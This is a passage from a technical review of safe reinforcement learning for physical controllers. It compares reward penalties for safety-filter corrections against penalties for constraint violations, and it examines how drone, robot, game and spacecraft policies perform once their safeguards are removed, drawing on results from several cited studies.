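When the safeguard changes a proposal $a$ into $\tilde a$, the designer usually subtracts one of these amounts from the reward:

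$$p = c, \qquad p = w\,\lVert a-\tilde a\rVert, \qquad p = w\,\lVert a-\tilde a\rVert^2.$$

The first penalty is the same for every correction, the second is proportional to the size of the correction, and the third grows with its square. None of the three applies to a safe proposal.

In the one-dimensional task, actions up to 0.5 are safe and the best action is 0.2. Projection turns every higher proposal into 0.5, which earns −0.09. With $c$ and $w$ both set to 1, the penalties have these effects:

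| Penalty | Reward for proposing 0.6 | Reward for proposing 0.9 | Slope at 0.6 | Slope at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.09 | −0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | −1.09 | −1.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance | −0.19 | −0.49 | −1 | −1 |
| Squared | −0.10 | −0.25 | −0.2 | −0.8 |

A constant penalty lowers the whole unsafe region by the same amount, leaving it flat with a step at its edge. A learner that follows exact slopes therefore still has no direction to move in at 0.9. A stochastic learner can benefit from the step if some of its proposals land on the safe side. If its proposals average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the constant penalty adds a slope of −0.27 to the average reward. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the added slope is only about −0.001, because the policy hardly ever proposes a safe action.

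Under the other two penalties, 0.6 is better than 0.9 even for a policy that has never proposed a safe action. The slope of the squared penalty falls to zero at 0.5, so the proposal approaches that edge more and more slowly. The distance penalty keeps the same slope all the way, so a learner that takes finite steps will soon cross the edge, and the task's own reward then leads it towards 0.2. Small corrections also add very little to the squared penalty. Ten corrections of 0.1 total 1 under the distance penalty but only 0.1 under the squared one.

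There is little direct evidence on which form of penalty is best. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues chose the squared penalty because it gave the best results in their trials, but they don't publish the comparison. *CommonPower* (Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff, 2024) describes a software library for controlling power grids that offers a constant penalty and a distance penalty. With either penalty, the library stores the proposed action with the penalised reward, because storing executed actions can mislead on-policy learners.

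A weight that works on one machine is little guide to the right weight for another, because the right weight depends on the units of the action and the scale of the reward. If the safeguard changes the car's acceleration from +2 m/s² to 0, the squared correction is 4. An engineer who measures acceleration in multiples of gravity gets about 0.04 for the same event, and would need a weight roughly a hundred times larger for the same penalty.

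A penalty in the reward doesn't solve the zero-gradient problem of a safeguarded policy. Markgraf and colleagues point out that the projection's Jacobian removes the same directions from the gradient whatever the reward is.

### Violation penalties come later

A violation penalty is the older and more common way to discourage unsafe behaviour. The designer subtracts a constant $\beta$ from the reward when the system breaks a constraint, or replaces the whole reward with $-\beta$. This needs no safeguard and no model, but the learner receives the penalty only after the harm has occurred.

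The delay can be long. Suppose the car is 42 metres from the wall at 20 m/s and accelerates at 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second. It can no longer stop in time, and even if it brakes at full force, it hits the wall about 3.5 seconds later at nearly 3 m/s. The violation penalty comes about 35 steps after the mistake, and every action in between was the best one available. The learner needs many crashes to work out which action was at fault. With a safeguard and a correction penalty, the learner is penalized in the same step in which it proposes to accelerate, and the size of the correction shows roughly how far the proposal was from being safe.

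### Whether a penalty changes the best policy

Subtracting a correction penalty from the reward could make the learner aim for the wrong thing. Two groups take different positions on this, and both are right under different conditions. Markgraf and colleagues write that the penalty changes the goal of the optimisation. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues argue that learning should still lead to an optimal safe policy if the safeguard also filters the actions, since an optimal policy would never propose an action that needs correcting.

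Take any deterministic policy $\pi$, and let $\pi'$ be the policy that proposes what the safeguard would have made of $\pi$'s actions, $\pi'(s) = \phi(s,\pi(s))$. The machine does exactly the same under both. But $\pi'$ proposes only safe actions, which the safeguard leaves alone, so it pays no penalty. With $J$ for the ordinary return under the safeguard and $J_w$ for the return after penalties,

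$$J_w(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi) \;=\; J(\pi') \;=\; J_w(\pi').$$

The best penalised return therefore equals the best ordinary return, and any policy that maximises the first also maximises the second. Where several proposals lead to the same best executed action, the penalty's only effect is to make the safe proposal the best choice for the learner.

This requires the safeguard to be on during training. If the designer penalizes proposals that the safeguard would correct but executes them anyway, an unsafe action may earn more reward than the penalty subtracts. The policy network must also be able to represent $\pi'$. The highest safe acceleration drops from +3 to −5 m/s² in the quarter of a second the car takes to go from 45 to 40 metres before the wall. A network that can produce only a more gradual drop must either incur penalties along the way or start braking early, and a large penalty weight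 makes it brake early.

Exploration noise also breaks the argument. A bell-curve policy can't confine its proposals to the safe set, so if its average lies on the edge, the learner pays for about half of them. Suppose the reward is $-(\tilde a-1)^2$ and actions above 0.5 are unsafe. The best safe action is then exactly 0.5, which earns −0.25. Let the policy propose actions with mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation of 0.2, under a squared penalty with weight $w$. At the best mean, the gain from proposing slightly more balances the extra penalty:

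$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-a)\,;\ a<0.5\big] \;=\; w\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(a-0.5,\ 0)\big],$$

where the left-hand side counts only the proposals below 0.5. At $\mu = 0.5$ the left-hand side is 0.330 and the expectation on the right is 0.080, so the best mean sits on the limit when $w$ is about 4.1. The table shows the solution for other weights.

| Weight | Best mean | Share of noisy proposals that need correcting | Reward if the trained policy runs without noise |
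|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 74% | −0.25 |
| 4.1 | 0.50 | 50% | −0.25 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 34% | −0.34 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 8% | −0.61 |

Without a penalty, a higher mean is always better because fewer proposals fall short of the limit. Small penalty weights don't reduce performance here once the noise is removed, though the safeguard still has to correct the policy at every step. With large weights, the policy learns to stay below the limit when it should be at it. Less noise reduces this distortion. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the best mean stays at or above the limit for weights up to about 13.5.

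If the best action is well inside the safe set, as in the task where it is 0.2, the noise rarely pushes the action into the unsafe region, so the distortion is small.

### Training a quadrotor under a predictive filter

The most detailed experiment on correction penalties is by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues (preprint 2024, published in a robotics journal in 2025). They trained PPO to fly a simulated Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor with twelve state variables, using five seeds for each setting. The policy sets the thrust of the four rotors 50 times a second and has five seconds to fly a figure of eight. Each step earns $\exp(-2e^2)$, where $e$ is the distance from the reference in metres, so a perfect flight earns 250.

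The drone's position limits are 5% smaller than the figure, and its speed, tilt and rotation are also limited. The drone can't follow the reference to its outermost points without breaking a limit, so the best safe flight runs along the edge of the allowed region.

The safeguard is a predictive filter that plans 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds, ahead. It allows for model errors as large as the largest seen in trials with random states and actions. To ensure that the filter always finds a plan, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues let it exceed the state limits slightly at a large penalty, so small violations remain possible.

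They tested three changes to ordinary training, alone and in every combination. The first filters actions during training as well as afterwards. The second subtracts the squared correction from the reward, with a weight of 1. This penalty can be used without the first change, because the filter can calculate the correction it would have made while the drone executes the action originally proposed.

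The third change, a *safe reset*, affects how each episode starts. Simulated episodes often start in a random state that breaks no limit, but from some of these states no controller can avoid breaking one later. If the car's training episodes began at random distances of up to 100 metres and random speeds of up to 20 m/s, it would be unable to stop in time in about 13% of them. A safe reset redraws the starting state until the filter can find a safe plan from it. The designer doesn't need a formula for the safe set, and the learner doesn't waste episodes in which failure is unavoidable.

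Penalizing corrections reduced violations in training, raised the return and made the controls smoother. Safe resets clearly sped up learning and raised the final return. Filtering actions brought violations during training close to zero, especially when combined with safe resets. The learner with all three changes had the highest return and the fewest violations.

The final tests may have favoured the learners with safe resets. All controllers flew from the same hundred starting states, which the filter had certified as it does in a safe reset. The other learners had spent part of their training on states that never came up in the test.

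With all three changes, each training step took about five times as long as in ordinary training, because the filter solves an optimisation problem at every step. Learners with filtering and safe resets needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a return of 200, but reaching that level in this simulation would still take about twice as much computing time. The extra computation is worthwhile where steps are slow or expensive, as on a real drone.

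### The effect of the weight

In a second experiment, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues varied the weight $w$ of the correction penalty for learners with all three changes. For comparison, they trained ordinary learners with violation penalties $\beta$ of different sizes. The filter was on for every controller in the final test, including those trained without it.

| Training | Return | Roughness of the controls | Steps with violations in training | Time per training step |
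|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, β = 0 | 200.2 | 16.4 | 82.8% | 2.3 ms |
| Ordinary, β = 0.01 | 208.3 | 10.0 | 78.0% | 2.7 ms |
| Ordinary, β = 0.1 | 210.3 | 4.7 | 67.0% | 2.8 ms |
| Ordinary, β = 1 | 199.1 | 3.2 | 74.5% | 2.8 ms |
| All changes, w = 0.1 | 212.6 | 9.4 | 0.23% | 14.6 ms |
| All changes, w = 1 | 214.1 | 7.5 | 0.22% | 11.6 ms |
| All changes, w = 10 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% | 13.5 ms |
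| All changes, w = 100 | 202.4 | 3.0 | 0.22% | 12.6 ms |

A weight of 1 worked best, raising the return by about 7% over ordinary training without penalties. Under the reward formula, this gain is equivalent to staying a steady 28 cm from the reference instead of 33 cm. A weight of 100 lost most of the gain, as one would expect from the example with exploration noise, since PPO also explores at random and the best flight runs along the edge. For weights between 0.1 and 10, the return changed by less than 2%, so on this task the designer only had to find the right order of magnitude.

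The advantage over the best violation penalty was much smaller, at 214.1 to 210.3. The standard deviation is about 14 for both, though part of it comes from variation among the starting states, and every controller had the same set. The two controllers also differ in more than the penalty, because only one trained with filtering and safe resets. The result therefore can't show that penalising corrections is better than penalising violations.

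The learners differ most in safety during training. Penalizing violations did little to prevent them. They still occurred in at least two thirds of training steps, and penalties above 1 stopped the learner from converging. With all three changes, violations occurred in about one step in 450. The fastest ordinary learner needed 1.8 times as many steps to pass a return of 200 as the fastest learner with all three changes, which used a weight of 10.

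### Repeated corrections and oscillation

To see how chattering arises, suppose the car has a speed limit of 20 m/s, its policy always proposes +3 m/s², and the safeguard brakes at full force for one step whenever the proposal would take the car over the limit. At 19.8 m/s, the safeguard slows the car to 19.3. The policy accelerates it to 19.6 and then 19.9, and the safeguard brakes again. The acceleration jumps between +3 and −5 m/s² every few tenths of a second, although holding 20 m/s would be faster and smoother.

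With projection, this car would hold its speed, but projection can still cause oscillation in machines with more inertia, such as a drone. The policy tilts the drone towards the reference, the filter levels it, and the policy tilts it again once the drone is back inside its limits.

To measure this, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues calculate how fast the executed actions change over a flight, with a time step of $\Delta t$:

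$$R = \sqrt{\sum_k \left\lVert \frac{\tilde a_k-\tilde a_{k-1}}{\Delta t}\right\rVert^2}.$$

The roughness in the table fell steadily from 9.4 to 3.0 as the correction penalty grew. For ordinary training without penalties it was 16.4, with a standard deviation of 17.0, so some flights must have been far rougher than others.

Violation penalties smoothed the controls almost as well as correction penalties. A violation penalty of 0.1 and a correction penalty with weight 10 gave practically the same return, with roughness values of 4.7 and 3.8 respectively. The setting with the highest return had a roughness of 7.5, so a designer who cares about motor wear might prefer a larger weight than the one that maximises the return.

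The filter itself can also reduce oscillation. In the final tests, it selected each action to limit both the current correction and the expected correction at the next step. This made the flights smoother for every kind of training and required little extra computation.

### Flights with a real drone

For the real flights, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained the policies in a simulation that included the Crazyflie's own software, with random variations and added noise. The policy chose the drone's tilt in two directions 25 times a second, and the built-in controller handled the rest of the control. The drone had to fly a horizontal figure of eight twice in 15 seconds, staying within 0.95 metres of the centre in each direction. A perfect flight would have earned a reward of 375. The table gives averages over five flights.

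| Training | Return | Roughness | Steps with violations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, β = 0 | 263.5 | 237.3 | 47.7% |
| Ordinary, β = 1 | 311.7 | 143.8 | 14.3% |
| All changes, w = 0.1 | 314.2 | 234.8 | 11.9% |
| All changes, w = 1 | 316.1 | 199.9 | 6.3% |
| All changes, w = 10 | 305.5 | 154.0 | 2.7% |

A weight of 1 was again the best of those tested. It raised the return by 20% over ordinary training without penalties, a larger gain than in the first simulation. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest that the filter was more cautious on the real drone, so a policy trained without it faced a bigger change.

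But a learner could get most of this gain without a filter in training. The learner with a violation penalty of 1 came within 1.5% of the best return, beating the learner with a correction weight of 10, and flew more smoothly than all the others. On a task this simple, the main argument for training with the filter is again that it prevents violations during training, though it did so less completely here than before because of the noise and the slightly flexible limits.

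The filter increased computing time by a much smaller proportion here, only about 14%, because the drone's software already made each simulated step slow. Its guarantee was weaker, however, because it allowed only for model errors up to 0.052. The largest measured error was 0.127, although some of the measurements were outliers.

### Tasks where penalties did harm

Markgraf and colleagues' full results for each weight show how badly the squared penalty can work. Each cell gives the return in the safeguarded environment, where closer to zero is better, with the number of corrections per episode in brackets.

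| | No penalty | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, pendulum | −11.5 (0) | −13.2 (0) | −29.3 (0) | −23.3 (0) | −45.5 (0) |
| TD3, quadrotor | −49.4 (194) | −49.8 (170) | −43.8 (64) | −43.3 (66) | −42.8 (46) |
| TD3, energy | −16.1 (17) | −18.7 (3) | −20.0 (0) | −23.1 (0) | −20.9 (0) |
| TD3, navigation | −34.2 (84) | −34.2 (86) | −32.7 (80) | −39.1 (94) | −48.1 (97) |
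| A2C, pendulum | −177.1 (170) | −32.9 (1) | −24.6 (0) | −114.2 (51) | −156.4 (39) |
| A2C, quadrotor | −66.1 (200) | −50.5 (162) | −52.8 (98) | −50.3 (64) | −51.5 (80) |
| A2C, energy | −14.1 (17) | −14.1 (13) | −13.9 (7) | −13.7 (5) | −13.4 (2) |
| A2C, navigation | −19.5 (57) | −22.0 (66) | −41.3 (97) | −50.2 (100) | −56.1 (100) |

On the quadrotor, the learners without a penalty needed correcting at practically every step, and penalties helped both algorithms at nearly every weight. On the pendulum, TD3 learned to avoid corrections without a penalty, and adding one made the return worse, by a factor of about four with a weight of 2. The penalty applied to exploratory proposals during training, which may have made the policy too cautious to balance well. The scale of the penalty may also have contributed. The torque ranges from −8 to 8, so if the penalty uses these units, a correction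 of 2 with weight 1 reduces the reward by 4, while a lean of 0.1 radians reduces it by only 0.01 per step.

Without a penalty, A2C did not improve on the pendulum. It improved with penalty weights of 0.1 and 0.5, but most of that improvement disappeared with weights of 1 and 2. The range of useful weights was much narrower than on the simulated Crazyflie.

Reducing corrections does not always produce a better controller. In the energy task, a penalty weight of 1 eliminated corrections with TD3 but worsened the return.

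On the navigation task, where the best route passes close to obstacles, a penalty weight of 0.1 made A2C slightly worse, by less than the variation between runs. Larger weights made it much worse and increased the number of corrections, until the safeguard was intervening 100 times in every episode. The squared penalty may partly explain this, because a policy can keep its total penalty low by making many proposals that are only slightly unsafe. Markgraf and colleagues didn't test a constant penalty, which would be as large for these proposals as for very unsafe ones.

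### Five households and a shared electricity price

Penalties had a clearer benefit in a study with several learners. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Price-Based Demand Response*, Markgraf and Althoff (2023) simulated five households on a January day, each with a battery and an electric heating system. One learner per household decided how much power these should use. The electricity price rose with total demand, so each learner's decisions affected the others' costs.

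Each household had a predictive safeguard that projected the proposed action onto the set of actions that would keep the limits for the rest of the day, even with the worst expected forecast errors. Rooms had to stay between 20 and 26 °C, and the battery had to be at least half full at the end of the day. The penalty was proportional to the size of the correction.

Markgraf and Althoff trained two versions of PPO with six seeds each. In one, the critic used data from all households during training, and in the other, it used data only from its own household. The table shows the best controllers from each kind of training. The community's cost includes the cost of supplying electricity and the residents' discomfort.

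| Training | Community cost | Peak load | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from all households, with penalty | 6,643 | 20.9 | 48 |
| Data from all households, no penalty | 6,799 | 29.1 | 446 |
| Data from one household, with penalty | 6,704 | 22.5 | 98 |
| Data from one household, no penalty | 6,798 | 26.4 | 408 |
| Best schedule with perfect knowledge | 6,564 | 18.4 | – |

No controller could have got the total cost below 6,564. Of the cost above that, the penalty removed two thirds when the critic used data from all households and 40% when it didn't, although the saving is small as a share of the total. The learners with a penalty also improved faster. Markgraf and Althoff suggest that the additional data could explain the low peak load in the first row, but it can't be the whole reason, since the learner with the same data and no penalty had the highest peak of all.

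These are the best controllers from several runs on a single day, so the typical gain may be smaller. Markgraf and colleagues later cited the study as showing that proportional penalties often do better than constant penalties or none, but the workshop version compares a proportional penalty only with none.

### Penalties with a safeguard that is still learning

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* applies a correction penalty with a safeguard that changes during training. The method starts from recorded data and trains seven neural networks as a model of how the machine moves. It treats the model as unreliable where the networks' predictions disagree. It then trains a safeguard inside this model to avoid failures and unreliable regions. The method trains the controller under this safeguard, collects new data from the machine, and repeats the process.

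The safeguard divides the possible actions with a single flat boundary and projects unsafe proposals onto it. Its own policy outputs a vector $u$ with a length between 0 and 1. The vector points to the safe side, and its length determines how much the safeguard forbids. For a machine with one motor and actions from −1 to 1, an output of −0.3 permits actions from −1 to 0.4, which is 70% of the range. The training objective favours short vectors to keep restrictions small.

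The method subtracts the distance between the proposed and executed actions from the reward with a weight of 1, giving $r - \lVert a-\tilde a\rVert$. It stores each real step in two forms, one with the proposed action and the penalised reward to train the controller, and one with the executed action to train the model. The controller's records become inaccurate when the safeguard changes, so the method discards them at the start of each round and keeps the model's.

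The tests used ten seeds on each of two simulated tasks. A cart had to carry an upright pole to a goal near the end of its track, and a two-legged robot had to walk without falling or jumping too high. The method had at least a hundred times fewer failures than three other learning methods, and it failed at most once per run on the cart. Among the safe methods, it earned the highest return on the cart and about the same as the best on the walker. A similar method without a safeguard earned a higher return on both tasks.

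The failure count excludes the initial data, which was collected without safety constraints over 30,000 steps on the cart and 4 million on the walker. The experiments also didn't test a version without the correction penalty, so they don't show how much it contributed. The penalty might even be counterproductive in this setting, because it discourages proposals beyond the edge of the region the model has learned, while the safeguard becomes less restrictive only as the controller collects data from that edge. On the walker, the return hardly improved from round to round, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of expanding the learned region when there are many state variables.

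## What happens when the safeguard is removed

Designers sometimes want to train a controller with a safeguard and then run it without one, because the safeguard may be too slow or may need information that the machine lacks in use. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, timed a joint safeguard for twenty robots sharing a floor. It took 16.9 milliseconds per decision, a third of the time available, and needed every robot's state and proposed action.

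Good results with the safeguard on don't show that the policy can perform well without it. The guarantees in earlier sections apply to the actions that are executed, not to the ones the policy proposes. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) reaches the usual conclusion that the safeguard has to stay on after training.

### A policy that never learned to brake

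The car in the earlier example has to cover 100 metres and stop just in front of the wall. If its policy proposes full acceleration, +3 m/s², in every state, a safeguard that uses projection accepts this until the car is 37.5 metres from the wall, then replaces it with full braking, the only safe action left. The trip takes 10.3 seconds, the best possible time. Without the safeguard, the same policy drives the car into the wall at 24.5 m/s.

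A policy that brakes by itself earns the same return as one that relies on the safeguard to brake, so training does not favor it. The training data also contain no case in which accelerating near the wall led to a collision. Gadipudi and colleagues add that action aliasing, in which the safeguard maps different proposed actions to the same executed action, can lead actor-critic methods to overvalue unsafe proposals because the safeguard prevents their harmful consequences.

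They also point out that a working safeguard keeps the machine out of near-collision states, so the policy has no training data from them. Once the safeguard is removed, one mistake can take the machine into such a state, where the network has to extrapolate.

Removing the safeguard changes nothing on a run where the policy never needs a correction, because the safeguard was passing every action unchanged. But a low intervention rate does not make removal safe. For example, if the car's policy brakes at full force but starts at 36 metres instead of 37.5, the safeguard corrects only one step in about a hundred. Without that correction, the car hits the wall at nearly 5 m/s.

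### Drone policies without their filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also tested their simulated Crazyflie policies without the predictive filter. The table gives the average return, with the standard deviation for the flights without the filter.

| Training | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, β = 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 ± 13.7 |
| Ordinary, β = 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 ± 10.1 |
| Ordinary, β = 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 ± 10.9 |
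| Ordinary, β = 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 ± 14.6 |
| With filter, w = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 ± 15.7 |
| With filter, w = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 ± 44.8 |
| With filter, w = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 ± 50.0 |
| With filter, w = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 ± 19.1 |

The policies trained with the two smaller correction penalties were almost useless without the filter. A return of 11.2 corresponds to staying about 1.25 metres from the reference throughout. One of these two, trained with a penalty weight of 1, had the best return of any policy when the filter was on, so a designer who tunes the weight that way may well choose a policy that can't fly without the filter.

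At a weight of 10, removing the filter left the average return unchanged but raised the standard deviation from 14 to 50. Since no flight can earn more than 250, a spread that wide means some flights went badly wrong. This could happen, for example, if about one flight in twenty earned nothing and the rest earned about 223. At a weight of 100, both the spread and the return were much smaller.

The jump between weights 1 and 10 resembles the earlier exploration-noise example, where only a larger penalty moved the policy's average proposal inside the safe set. However, the weights in the two examples aren't comparable.

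These returns don't measure safety. They leave out all penalties, and the reference path runs slightly outside the drone's position limits, so a drone can earn a higher return by breaking those limits. This probably explains part of why the policies trained without the filter earned higher returns. Every policy in the table broke constraints once the filter was off, though those trained with higher penalties of either kind did so less often. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore advise keeping the filter even when training penalises corrections.

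### Training for use without a safeguard

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) aimed to train policies that don't need a safeguard once trained. During training, a safeguard based on a barrier function projects unsafe proposals, and an extra reward term penalises a proposal for breaking the barrier condition and for its distance from the executed action.

They tested the two parts on a simple navigation task. The controller sets the velocity of a disc in a walled square and has to steer it to a goal without hitting an obstacle or a wall. They trained four policies with PPO and tested each in 1,000 random layouts. Only the two policies that had trained with the safeguard were also tested with it on.

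| Training | Success with safeguard | Success without safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Reward term only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Safeguard only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The policy trained with the safeguard alone clearly depended on it. It performed almost perfectly with the safeguard on, but did worse than a policy with no safety training when the safeguard was removed.

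When the safeguard was removed, training with both the safeguard and the reward term gave a success rate only 0.8 percentage points higher than training with the reward term alone, a difference no larger than chance would produce over 1,000 layouts. That is too small to support Yang and colleagues' claim that the combination explains the good results, although only the combination reaches the goal in the example layout they plot. With random disturbances added to the motion, the gap widened to 91.7% against 87.6%, so training with the safeguard may have made the policy somewhat more robust. The safeguard's clearer benefit was during training, where it prevented violations and sped up learning. Even the best policy failed in 7.3% of layouts without the safeguard, compared with 1% with it.

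They also ran policies trained with the full method on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, with no safeguard at runtime. The robot slowed down or turned aside when its velocity command would have taken it into an obstacle. It also climbed stairs indoors and outdoors without any sensor that could detect them, including steps 30 centimetres high. With a policy trained without the method, the robot caught its feet on steps of that height and stumbled. They reported no success rates for these demonstrations. The stair policy was also trained with changed rewards for lifting the feet, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the safeguard or of the barrier term.

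Gadipudi and colleagues later tried the same method on robots that have to cross each other's paths, using SAC instead of PPO. Without the safeguard, a single robot collided in at most 4% of episodes. With three robots, collisions occurred in 3% to 67% of episodes, depending on the robots' dynamics, what they could sense and the number of obstacles.

In the hardest setting, with four obstacles and robots that could sense only their surroundings, SAC trained with the safeguard and without the reward term brought every robot to its goal, but collisions occurred in 98.3% of episodes. Adding the term cut collisions to 44%, but only 11% of the robots reached their goals. Gadipudi and colleagues explain that the term penalises approaching any obstacle or robot, and in a crowded crossing every route passes close to one.

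To fill this gap in the data, the researchers generate artificial states during training in which robots are about to collide, compute the action the safeguard would take in each, and train the policy to imitate it. No robot has to enter these states. With this addition, the SAC learner had no collisions in 300 test episodes of the same setting. With sixteen robots in the arena instead of the three used in training, it had collisions in 13% of episodes, compared with 100% for SAC without the addition. This is good evidence that missing near-collision states cause much of the policy's dependence on the safeguard, at least on this task.

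They also prove that small errors don't build up. Let $h$ be a robot's distance from an obstacle beyond a required margin, and suppose the barrier rule lets it approach at a speed of at most $\alpha h$. If the policy never exceeds that speed by more than $\bar\nu$, then

$$h \ge -\frac{\bar\nu}{\alpha}$$

at all times, for robots that set their velocity directly and start outside the margin. With $\alpha$ = 3 per second and a margin of 7.5 centimetres, the policy can exceed the permitted speed by up to 0.225 m/s at every step without touching an obstacle. So a policy needn't copy the safeguard perfectly to be safe without it, provided that the designer leaves a margin and can bound the policy's errors. On real Crazyflies, in groups of three and five, every drone reached its goal without contact in 17 of 18 flights.

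### Snakes that trained under a shield

The evidence against relying on penalties comes from a computer game. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained a snake to collect its apples before a rival snake collected its own, without crashing into the rival or itself. At each crossing, a shield calculated the probability of a collision within 15 steps for every available corridor, and blocked any corridor where that probability exceeded a threshold.

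The learner used deep Q-learning. In some runs the shield also gave feedback. Whenever it blocked an action, the learner updated the value of that action with a reward of −100, without trying it. Losing a game also gave a reward of −100.

All the shielded learners earned more than the unshielded one during training. Könighofer and colleagues then ran the trained policies for 1,000 games each, with and without a shield. These are the numbers of wins for a snake whose rewards encouraged it to cut off its rival, which means getting dangerously close:

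| Training | Wins with shield | Wins without shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 913 | 870 |
| Shield, no penalty | 906 | 698 |
| Shield with penalty, blocks risks above 1% | 919 | 776 |
| Shield with penalty, blocks risks above 50% | 925 | 741 |

With the shield on, the policies performed similarly. Without it, the snake that had trained unshielded won most often, and regular tests during training showed that it also crashed less. Under the strict shield, the penalty closed 78 wins of the 172-win gap between the shielded and unshielded learners. For a second, more cautious snake, which earned nothing for cutting off its rival, the penalty with the strict shield reduced collisions considerably.

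Könighofer and colleagues tentatively suggest that the penalty comes too long before the danger it stands for. The protected learner loses 100 points for entering a corridor where a collision might follow many steps later, whereas an unprotected learner loses them for crashing.

This explanation doesn't fit well with the drone and navigation studies. The drone's filter plans 20 steps ahead, so its penalty can also come long before any limit is broken, but the policies with large weights kept their average return without the filter. The barrier term of Yang and colleagues penalises fast approaches while the disc is still clear of the obstacle, and it worked well. An early penalty should make learning easier, because it falls on the action that leads towards the violation.

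A more likely cause is that the snake's penalty doesn't depend on the degree of danger. In the other two studies, the penalty grows with the size of the correction. Under the strict shield, a corridor with a 2% risk of collision brings a 100-point penalty, the same as certain death, although the expected loss is only about 2 points. A corridor with a risk just under 1% brings no penalty. The network therefore has to learn a sharp boundary that depends on the positions of both snakes and on a calculation that isn't included in its input. When it gets the boundary wrong, the size of the penalty doesn't help it distinguish a slight risk from a fatal one.

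The strict shield also kept the snake out of positions where a collision was likely, so the policy had little practice in escaping from them. The lenient shield allowed risks of up to 50%, yet the snake trained under it won fewer games without a shield than the snake trained under the strict one. Experience of danger therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the lenient shield also blocked, and so penalised, fewer actions.

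### Switching the shield off gradually

A learner can also experience the consequences of its mistakes if the designer withdraws the shield before training ends. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of withdrawing it in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. They used six small grid worlds in which the learner can't see the full state, for instance because its view is limited or its position is uncertain. The shield masked every action that might lead to a forbidden state or a dead end.

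Carr and colleagues trained REINFORCE, a basic on-policy algorithm, for 5,000 episodes. In two of the settings, they kept the shield fully on for the first 1,000 episodes, then either switched it off at once or applied it at each step with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The table gives the number of episodes with a violation, averaged over the six tasks.

| Training | Violations during training | Violations after training |
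|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

After the shield was suddenly switched off, the learner violated a constraint in about 47% of its 4,000 unprotected episodes, compared with 63% for the learner that never had one. The early training evidently taught it something about the tasks but little about avoiding danger.

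The gradual method did far better. Its count during training was low partly because the shield was still working some of the time, so the count after training is the better comparison. While the shield fades, an unsafe action occasionally gets through and the learner receives the bad reward that follows. Most of its actions are still safe, so it can correct one habit at a time without its performance collapsing.

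The method requires an average of 27 real violations, so it suits simulations or tasks in which a violation is undesirable but not disastrous. Carr and colleagues have in mind shields that are stricter than necessary. Five violations still remained, and the environments are small, with few actions. A robot with continuous actions and many more states might need many more violations to learn the same thing.

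### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what the studies compare. Wherever researchers trained policies under a safeguard both with and without a penalty, or with a weak and a strong one, the stronger penalty generally left the policy less dependent on the safeguard, including in the snake game. Whether the result is also better than a policy trained without a safeguard depends on how heavily the unprotected learner was penalized for unsafe behavior. In Könighofer and colleagues' snake game, the unprotected learner lost 100 points with every lost game, so it had a strong incentive to play safely. In Yang and colleagues' navigation task, the incentive was weak, because a collision took away 1 point while a single step at full speed towards the goal earned 20.

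Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues studied dependence on the safeguard more systematically in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022). They trained 880 policies, with ten seeds per setting, and tested them with the safeguard on and off. On a pendulum, policies trained with PPO showed no dependence, whether or not the reward included a penalty for corrections. The harder task was to dock a simulated spacecraft without exceeding a speed limit that falls as the craft gets closer.

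The table shows how often PPO docked successfully. Both kinds of safeguard hand control to a backup controller. One checks a formula for the safe set, and the other simulates the backup controller to test whether it could still keep the craft safe.

| Task and safeguard | No penalty, on | No penalty, off | Penalty, on | Penalty, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions, formula | 85% | 83% | 88% | 89% |
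| Two dimensions, simulation | 92% | 34% | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions, simulation | 50% | 44% | 89% | 92% |

Controllers trained on the same two-dimensional task with the same algorithm and penalty came to depend on one safeguard but not the other. In all three rows, the penalty raised success after the safeguard was removed, but it didn't always prevent dependence. The penalty was only 0.001 points per correction, so it could subtract at most 1 point over a full episode, which is what the craft earned for docking. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of larger penalties to future work.

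Success rates can also hide unsafe behaviour. In the first row, the policy trained without a penalty docked in 83% of attempts on its own, but it broke the speed limits in about 155 of the 230 steps in an average attempt. The policy trained with the penalty broke them in about one step out of 700. Counting only successful dockings would have missed nearly all of this difference.

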